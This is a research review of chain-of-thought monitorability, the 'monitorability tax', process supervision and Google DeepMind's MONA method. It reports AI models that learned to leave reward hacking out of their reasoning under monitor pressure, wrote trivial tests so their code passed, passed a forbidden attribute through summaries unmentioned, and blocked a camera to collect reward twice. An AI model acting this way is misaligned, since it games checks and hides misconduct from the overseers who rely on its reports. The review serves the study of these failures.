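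R1 ranked third for usefulness in the same comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its reasoning is often gibberish. But Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, and Jose found that reasoning became less legible as questions got harder. The usefulness result may therefore not extend to harder problems.

Xiong and colleagues followed two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, through 800 steps of training that rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. To score monitorability, they mostly added hints to questions and had a monitor judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score was the monitor's success rate on influenced answers multiplied by its success rate on the others, so a monitor that caught 80% of the influenced answers and correctly cleared 90% of the rest would score 0.72.

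The effect depended heavily on the training data. These are the changes in that score, averaged over both models and several kinds of test:

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
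| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, though the table somewhat overstates this. Its early figure is the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. However, science training made the 4-billion-parameter model slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

Capability and monitorability were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied. On maths, the smaller model became more monitorable as it became more capable, while the larger one became less monitorable. This is compatible with the ranking of the 12 models, because the measures differ. A terse solution can mention the hint that influenced it and still omit the algebra that a weaker model would need.

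Some results suggested a tradeoff between monitorability and performance. Letting the models write longer reasoning during training could improve their performance but reduce the gain in monitorability. Instruction-following data improved monitorability the most early on, but while capability generally rose with training, it did not when models trained on that data alone. Xiong and colleagues avoided this second problem by training on the other domains first and then adding 600 steps of instruction following. The main drawback was the extra computation. With the added stage, the 4-billion-parameter model's best monitorability score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without it.

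It is less clear whether the reasoning became more faithful. The gains were accompanied by less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, but not by answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model that attends closely to its prompt may just be more likely to mention a hint.

### The monitorability tax

Developers have several incentives to reward or penalise, during training, what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "monitorability tax" for the gains in capability or running cost that developers give up by not doing so.

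They expect reasoning to be readable if developers leave it alone. A model first learns from human writing, so the text that best helps it reach an answer is likely to be ordinary language about the task. Training on results then reinforces that text.

Being able to read a model's reasoning helps a monitor a lot. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model on programming tasks, the model discovered two general ways to avoid the tests. A program could identify both afterwards, which gave Baker and colleagues a reliable count. Their monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was checking. It caught 60% of the cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. Precision, the share of alarms that matched one of the two known tricks, fell slightly, from 81% to 77%.

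Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model not to trigger the monitor, rewarding it only if its code passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing in its reasoning. Early in training, it produced more genuine solutions than a model trained on the tests alone, without reward hacking more often. With continued training, however, a model can learn to leave misconduct out of its reasoning while still engaging in it.

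Developers could try to stop training while pressure on the reasoning still helps. Baker and colleagues could tell when it began to do harm only because they had designed the tasks so that a program could detect cheating. Most real training has no such check, so they suggest that leaving the reasoning alone may be safer. The tax then includes the extra genuine solutions that early pressure would have produced.

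They also tried using the monitor without training against it. The model trained only on the tests attempted each task until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to a limit of 32, which can take up to 32 times as much computation. Early in training, even with the extra attempts, this model produced fewer genuine solutions than the model trained against the monitor. Midway through training, it often failed to produce any acceptable attempt within the limit.

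Companies can easily satisfy some of the incentives to shape a model's reasoning without changing the reasoning itself. A company that wants to show users polite, safe reasoning can have a separate model write a summary and leave the original untouched. Running costs are harder to reduce without changing the reasoning. Shorter reasoning saves money on every request, but gives a monitor less to read.

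DeepSeek used a language reward to make its model's reasoning more readable and accepted slightly worse coding as a result. Baker and colleagues would instead accept a performance loss, the monitorability tax, to avoid putting pressure on the reasoning. A developer could follow both policies, since rewarding a model for using English words doesn't encourage it to omit any particular subject. DeepSeek-AI was also fairly restrained in its other rewards. It didn't use learned reward models for reasoning steps, and it judged helpfulness from the final summary alone. But its safety reward covered the reasoning too, which is close to the kind of pressure Baker and colleagues warn about, because a model can satisfy such a reward by writing harmless-looking reasoning.

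### An accidental penalty at Google

A company can also apply this pressure by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

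During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning. If the number of hacks grew in line with the features that suggest them, the run ended with 126, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only about 10%, from 89 to 80. Anyone tracking the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement even though both total and unmentioned hacks had increased.

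Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning no longer affected the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. These figures show what a company protects by accepting the monitorability tax, but measuring the tax would require comparing how many problems the models in the two runs genuinely solved.

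According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made the same mistake as Google in around 8% of training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and it was at least the company's second such incident. Part of the monitorability tax is therefore ordinary engineering work, such as checking which text is used to compute each reward.

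Even with no pressure on it, reasoning can be an incomplete record. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked at difficult medical diagnoses that a model almost never got right without reasoning first. They compared how often it reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. If it was correct 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers:

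minimum share influenced = (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20%

By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model had to reason to reach the diagnosis, but it could take the patient's sex into account without writing about it.

Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring is reliable only when the monitored behaviour takes many consecutive steps of reasoning. If they are right, accepting the monitorability tax gives more protection against elaborate misconduct, which a model has to plan, than against a simple bias.

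### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning appears as text. Before writing each token, the model passes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, through a fixed stack of layers. Reasoning too long for one pass has to continue through the tokens the model writes, which is why the text is informative. A model that does more computation between tokens can write less. Baker and colleagues anticipated that larger models, which compute more per token, may need less written reasoning to perform equally well.

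*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had taken a step in this direction with Astra, a model it had not yet released. The technique, called recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before the model produces the next token. It improved Astra's performance but meant the model would reveal less of its reasoning. In *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lü (2026) writes that the extra internal computation can improve maths and coding while reducing cost, because the model relies less on long written reasoning, but gives no figures for these gains.

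The amount of readable reasoning lost depends on how many times the model runs its layers for each token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and so performs about 100 sequential steps per token. Running the layers twice would give it about 200 steps, and it would still have to write out long arguments. Running them 50 times would give it about 5,000, which might be enough to finish a substantial piece of reasoning without writing any of it down.

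OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, one of Baker's co-authors, replied that Astra is near the low end. Lü reports him as saying that the longest chain of sequential computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki agreed that monitoring written reasoning is fragile and becoming harder, but denied that architectural changes were the cause. He also said that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

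Critics worried less about Astra than about its successors. *OpenAI's new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He worried that OpenAI could now increase the number of repetitions enormously. Pachocki's figure does not resolve this concern, because it describes only one generation of models.

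Measuring the monitorability tax here would require comparing two versions of a model trained with the same amount of computation, one with repeated layers and one without. If the version with repeated layers reached the same scores at 70% of the other's running cost, a company that refused the technique would pay about 43% more for each answer. How much that matters commercially depends on what its competitors do. Lü reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing similar techniques, and that Pachocki wanted to keep inaccurate reports from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, suggested that it might take laws to prevent such a race.

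## Rewarding steps instead of results

A model rewarded only for right answers can reach them through wrong steps. Process supervision is meant to prevent this by scoring the steps, so that faulty reasoning isn't rewarded when it happens to produce the right answer. In maths experiments at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, feedback on steps reduced accuracy little or not at all. DeepSeek nevertheless decided against it when training R1, largely because a model can learn to exploit whatever scores its steps.

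### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured two error rates on grade-school math problems. The final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters judged the steps on 200 problems per model.

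In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? A model worked out that he uses 6 a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. The answer is right, so a program that checks only answers would reward the whole solution.

The researchers trained one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on its own attempts that reached the right answer, which is outcome supervision. They trained another to imitate complete human solutions, a form of process supervision. Each copy then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The final answer came either from a majority vote or from a reward model, which is trained to score solutions.

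| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement from outcome-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
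| Human solutions, then reinforcement from step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two copies differed by 1.2 points in final-answer error, which could easily be chance on 1,319 problems. Imitating human steps therefore did not measurably worsen final answers, and it cut reasoning errors by about two-fifths. The size of that cut is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The imitating copy's reasoning error rate was 4.8%, compared with 7.9% for the other copy, if only mistakes that both raters flagged count. The rates were 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough.

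The main expense was labelling. A human solution takes hundreds of tokens to write, while a final answer takes between one and four.

The outcome-trained reward model learned only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its judgements of individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally. This would explain why reinforcement learning with the two reward models gave nearly identical results, since the outcome-trained one was already checking steps.

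They warn that maths may be a special case, because a wrong step in a maths problem seldom leads to the right answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

### A better judge of finished solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 0.98 scores 0.82. If one of those steps falls to 0.10, the score drops to 0.08.

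The experiment did not train the solver by reinforcement. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The step-trained reward model's choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, which the solver could not have seen in training, choosing from 100 solutions per question gave these results:

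| Exam | Outcome-trained | Step-trained | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The outcome-trained reward model was a weak baseline here, since it did worse than a simple vote in all three AP subjects. The two reward models were also trained on different solutions. The step labels came mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier version of the reward model had rated highly, while the outcome labels came from a random sample about ten times as large.

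Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison with small models. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, labelled by the large step-trained model instead of by people. The models trained on step labels still made better choices at every training set size. The likely reason is that step labels locate the mistakes in a long solution. Labelling a whole solution "wrong" without locating the mistake conveys little on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains one.

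"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the tie in the DeepMind experiment to scale. In its data, a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels performed better only as their number grew.

They concluded from these results that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* limits the claim with the words "at least in the math domain". A more important limit for agents is that both reward models chose from the same solutions, so the experiment compared two judges and put no constraint on the solver. It is good evidence that step labels produce a better judge, but it doesn't show what happens when a solver trains against that judge for thousands of steps and could find its blind spots.

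### Why DeepSeek rewarded only results

DeepSeek tried step rewards early in R1's development and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's stated reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model that scores steps is also prone to reward hacking, and developers have to keep retraining it.

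Bug repair illustrates the first two difficulties. A step could be a sentence, a paragraph or a command. If the agent suspects the date parser, tests it and finds nothing wrong, the suspicion was mistaken, but the test may have been the best available step.

Other researchers have observed the reward hacking directly. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of computing the step reward penalised solutions with more steps, so a maths model learned to put its entire solution into a single step, which left the reward model with no separate steps to judge. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose step reward kept rising during training while its success rate peaked and then fell. The reward model had learned from 10,000 attempts by an earlier version of the agent, and the agent's behaviour drifted away from those attempts. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds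 that models can collect step rewards by writing long but empty intermediate steps.

The objection applies to learned judges in general. *DeepSeek-R1* rules out neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they score steps or outcomes. It relies instead on rules, such as comparing an answer with the known one or running code against tests. Much of the objection would not apply to steps that a program can check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes rewards based on such checks, and *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to control when step feedback applies.

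DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, turns results into training feedback by comparing attempts at the same problem. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt received

advantage = (its reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If an attempt writes "2 days in a day" but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces that nonsense too. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

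Reinforcement learning of this kind has spread since R1. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in maths, tool use, search and code. The OpenAI programming runs that Baker and colleagues monitored also rewarded passing tests. Where no reliable check exists, developers still need learned judges or human examples. In the second stage of R1's reinforcement training, DeepSeek used learned judges of helpfulness and safety for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The leading American companies publish few details of their rewards, so it is unclear how much they also use step scores.

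Another reason DeepSeek left the steps alone was its suspicion that human patterns of thought hold a model back. Human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that help a model reason. An intermediate version of R1 that had first learned from the conversational examples scored 73.9% on a Chinese maths olympiad after reinforcement training, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The finished R1 scored 78.8%, although it did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME. The versions also differed in other ways, including the reward for staying in one language, and a single olympiad has few problems. Even so, the olympiad scores are one of the few signs in DeepSeek's results that the suspicion may have been right.

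### When step rewards preserve the best outcome

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for step rewards to be harmless. At any point in a task, some actions lead to the best expected final outcome, provided the agent continues as well as possible. Some actions likewise lead to the highest total of step rewards. An agent that maximises step rewards is certain to get the best outcome if and only if, at every point,

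best actions by step reward ⊆ best actions by outcome

The two rewards can use entirely different numbers, as long as every action that scores highest on step rewards also scores highest on the outcome.

Suppose an agent fixing a bug can either patch the code now or reproduce the crash first, and a judge scores each step for visible progress.

| | Patch now | Reproduce the crash first |
|---|---|---|
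| Chance of a correct repair | 60% | 80% |
| Score for this step | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Score for the patch that follows | – | 0.8 |

If training credits each action only with its own score, patching now gets 0.7 and reproducing the crash gets 0.3, so an agent that correctly optimises this reward learns the method that fails more often. If the later patch's score also counts in full, reproducing the crash gets 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, which is more than patching now. If the later score has weight w, reproducing the crash gets 0.3 + 0.8w, which exceeds 0.7 only when w is greater than 0.5.

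Wu and colleagues prove that an imperfect judge still ranks the best action first if every total of step rewards is off by less than half the gap between the best and next-best outcomes. The gap here is 0.2, so the best action would stay first if the totals were off by less than 0.1.

Potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, meets the condition even with a bad judge. The judge gives each situation a potential Φ, a score for how promising it looks, and the potential is always zero once the task is over. If later rewards count in full, each step earns

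shaped reward = outcome reward + Φ after the step − Φ before it

The outcome reward is zero until the end. Suppose Φ is 0.5 at the start and 0.8 once the agent has reproduced the crash. Patching immediately earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on average. Reproducing the crash first earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the patch that follows earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 on average, for a total of 0.3. The totals differ by 0.2, the same as the difference between the two methods' success rates.

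Now suppose the judge mistakenly gives the reproduced crash a potential of only 0.2. That step earns −0.3, the patch earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the total is still 0.3, because the error in one step's reward is canceled in the next. A bad potential can slow learning, but it can't change which method is best.

Shaping leaves the ranking of methods unchanged. This makes it safe, but it also means that shaping does little for oversight, because it gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer a legible method. The general condition is slightly looser and lets step rewards favour a legible method that succeeds as often as an opaque one, with no loss of performance. But if the legible method succeeds less often, any reward that makes the agent choose it must violate the condition and lowers the success rate. A developer may accept that loss deliberately, for instance by replacing outcome feedback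 with an overseer's approval of each step.

Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task small enough to compute the best policy exactly. An agent has to identify a hidden target, and can consult unreliable tools, at a penalty, before it answers. Agents trained on outcomes behaved most like the optimal planner, and agents trained on shaped rewards stayed close to it. Agents trained on one-step rewards behaved most like a short-sighted rule that values only what the next query will reveal.

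The researchers then varied how much credit an action received for later progress, from none to full. The agents switched from mostly short-sighted to mostly optimal choices when this weight was between 0.5 and 0.7. The reward stopped violating the condition between 0.9 and 0.95, and raising the weight above that range made almost no difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards when the tools were described in ordinary language. All these judges followed fixed formulas, but a learned judge that the agent can fool may violate the condition in ways its developers do not foresee.

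### Locating faulty steps without step labels

The DeepMind experiment suggested that a model trained to predict outcomes may learn to check steps without being asked. Fan and colleagues turned this into a training method in September 2026. Their model reads a finished solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction.

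ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score from 63.8 to 77.7, and the score of a version built for longer reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2. The training used only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scores 56.5, though its older base model may account for much of the difference.

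The model's score for locating errors improved by 13.9 points when it could reason in writing before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them immediately.

Gains on agent tasks were much smaller. Three models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points at finding an agent's first mistake, but all three still averaged below 50%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to steps being less closely tied to outcomes in agent tasks. A wrong maths answer usually follows from a wrong line, but an agent may fail because it never looked in the right file, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, even though no single action was clearly invalid.

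They express this as a lower bound, measured in bits:

information about steps in the reasoning ≥ initial uncertainty − prediction error − looseness

The initial uncertainty is how uncertain the outcome is before the model reasons. The prediction error term grows with how often the model's verdict is wrong. Looseness is how uncertain the outcome would remain if we knew which steps were valid. Suppose the outcome starts as an even bet, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. With a looseness of 0.05 bits, as might hold in maths, the reasoning must contain at least 0.48 bits of information about the steps. With a looseness of 0.5 bits, that minimum falls to 0.03 bits. The model might still learn to check steps, but good predictions no longer require it.

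Outcome training can also go wrong in maths. One older 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect it had learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without finding where the error was.

### Step rewards for agents

Agents have more to gain from step rewards than maths models do, because they rarely succeed early in training. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter model's attempts at long tasks and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of groups no attempt succeeded, so the model would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts contained a useful signal, such as a command working or the agent finding a relevant object.

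Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. During training, an action earns credit if it uncovers relevant evidence or completes a required operation, and loses credit if the environment can't execute it. These step rewards supplement the outcome reward and don't replace it. Zhang and colleagues compared the final success rates on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop:

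| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 77.9% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 75.0% | 72.8% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

The step rewards raised success by 7.0 to 14.1 points over GRPO, which uses outcomes alone. But TRCA also changes how training divides credit among actions, by comparing actions that agents took in similar situations. GiGPO also does this but has no checklist, so the gain over GiGPO is a better estimate of what the checklist contributes. That gain is 3.7 to 5.3 points on ALFWorld and 11.0 to 13.4 on WebShop.

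GraphGPO also has no checklist. It works backwards from successful attempts to estimate how much each action helped, and it comes within 0.3 to 3.5 points of TRCA. The smallest gap is well within the variation between training runs. On ALFWorld, then, developers could get nearly all of the improvement by making better use of outcomes.

The larger part of TRCA's step reward resembles potential-based shaping, because the agent receives it for each increase in the share of checklist items completed. However, the potential doesn't return to zero at the end, so an agent keeps its reward for partial progress even when it fails. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best outcome therefore doesn't apply. Success still rose in these tasks, apparently because the checklist matched the goal closely enough.

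The checklist rewards an action for its effect on the environment, even if a person could not follow the agent's reasons for taking it. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, who studied maths, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often successful attempts contained reasoning errors, so their gains in success may have come with no improvement in legibility.

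## Training on approval of each step

An agent rewarded at each step can still learn methods that people don't understand, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action for the rewards that come after it. The agent can therefore learn an early step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to earn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a training method that removes this credit. An overseer, either a person or a model, forecasts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and the agent gets that forecast as its reward regardless of later results.

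MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic because it considers one step at a time, but the overseer looks ahead when approving each step.

### The two objectives

Let s be the agent's situation, a its action, r the reward and T the last step. At step i, ordinary training favours the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected value of [γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … up to step T]

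where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

The overseer's forecast can make up for the agent's short horizon. In the earlier bug-repair example, patching at once works 60% of the time and reproducing the crash first works 80%. An overseer who predicts these rates would score the two actions 0.6 and 0.8, so even an agent that considers only the score for its next action would reproduce the crash first.

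Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that MONA removes an agent's incentive to set up later rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises. In ordinary training, such chains run from each action through every later situation to every later reward. Under MONA, the objective for an action contains no later rewards, so there are no such chains. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to get, for instance by making a bad action look promising.

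The method therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, where the hack requires at least two steps. It does not prevent a single bad action that fools the overseer.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment used short Python problems. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues ran two kinds of training ten times each. They used the same rewards in both and changed only whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests.

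The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1, and the agent's code would pass 70% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and trivial tests to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the agent is rewarded more for writing trivial tests. Under MONA, only the 0.1 counts when the agent writes the tests, so it has no reason to prefer trivial ones.

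The ordinary agents learned to write trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, one of them handled a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then writing code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training scored higher on the agents' own tests, but MONA scored higher on tests that weren't used in training. Someone who saw only the measured reward would have wrongly concluded that MONA reduced performance. The MONA agents had also tried trivial tests during training, so they didn't avoid the hack just because they never found it.

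The size of the improvement depends heavily on the setup. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for progress by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer. They also knew about the flaw in the reward, and a check for repeated tests would have stopped the crudest version of the hack. The flaw stands in for ones that developers have missed. The experiment gives little idea of how much MONA would reduce performance if the reward were sound.

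Measured and true performance also differ outside experiments designed to separate them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave real software issues to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. The agent passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. A training method that lowers a test score by a few points may therefore sacrifice little that a reviewer would value.

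### A rule that lowers the score

In the second experiment, the agent had to decide on fictional loan applications without using one personal attribute of the applicant. It first summarised the application without the attribute, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the attribute in the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the permitted financial information matched the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while the forbidden attribute matched it every time. A match earned 1 and a mismatch −1, so an agent that kept to the rule could average at most

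0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agents came close to 0.4. The ordinary agents went well beyond it and rarely triggered the monitor, so information about the attribute must have passed through the summaries without being mentioned. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the attribute in each application, which sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but not the MONA agents'.

If the ordinary agents' accuracy is taken as nearly 100%, MONA lowers accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. All of that loss comes from obeying the rule. A developer who counts the rule as part of the task would see almost no loss, because the ordinary agents got their extra accuracy by breaking it. Unlike in the coding experiment, held-out data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the attribute did predict the rewarded decisions.

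In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning the attribute. It still used the attribute and left it out of its summaries. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention the attribute before this training began. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, described earlier, taught a model to mention less, but the loan agent omitted the attribute without any penalty. A developer who avoids putting pressure on the reasoning can therefore still end up with a misleading record.

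### Overseers with imperfect foresight

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The researchers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice. Because the grid is small, Farquhar and colleagues could vary the training horizon from one step (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary training).

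The approval was based on the forecasts of a policy that already did the task as intended, with random noise added to imitate an overseer with worse foresight. With perfect forecasts, the one-step agent behaved as intended. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but too long a horizon led it to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. A developer would have trouble finding that range in practice, because it depends on how many steps the hack takes.

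In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the result against data Google DeepMind had released from training a neural network on the same grid. Heath then replaced the perfect forecasts with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated the chances of intended behaviour and hacking, and Heath used the difference between these estimates as the reward.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
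|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned forecasts | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned version had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the original, so shorter training, rather than the more realistic overseer, may explain some or all of the drop from 99.9% to 11.9%. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, as Heath points out, so the 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Most of the new results come from single runs.

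Heath's partial replication seems to be the only one published. Nobody appears to have repeated the two language-model experiments, which would be harder to replicate because Google DeepMind released code only for the grid and kept some details of its language-model training private.

### Approval without results

The overseer has to judge how good a step seems without seeing what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues showed why by breaking this condition in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The copy did not learn, so the agent could not coordinate with a later version of itself. The agent instead learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, and the forbidden attribute affected decisions again.

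The researchers describe a range of ways to produce approval. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, and the researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. A prediction market might forecast further ahead, but its traders could value a step because they expect a hack to succeed. If an overseer waits for the result and scores each step accordingly, the method becomes ordinary training.

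Feedback takes more work under this condition, because it rules out methods such as GraphGPO that calculate step rewards from finished attempts. At the earlier figures of 31 tool calls per repair and 16 attempts per problem, an overseer would have to make about 500 forecasts per bug, while ordinary training needs only 16 test runs. The experiments with language models had just two steps per task, so they show little of this extra work.

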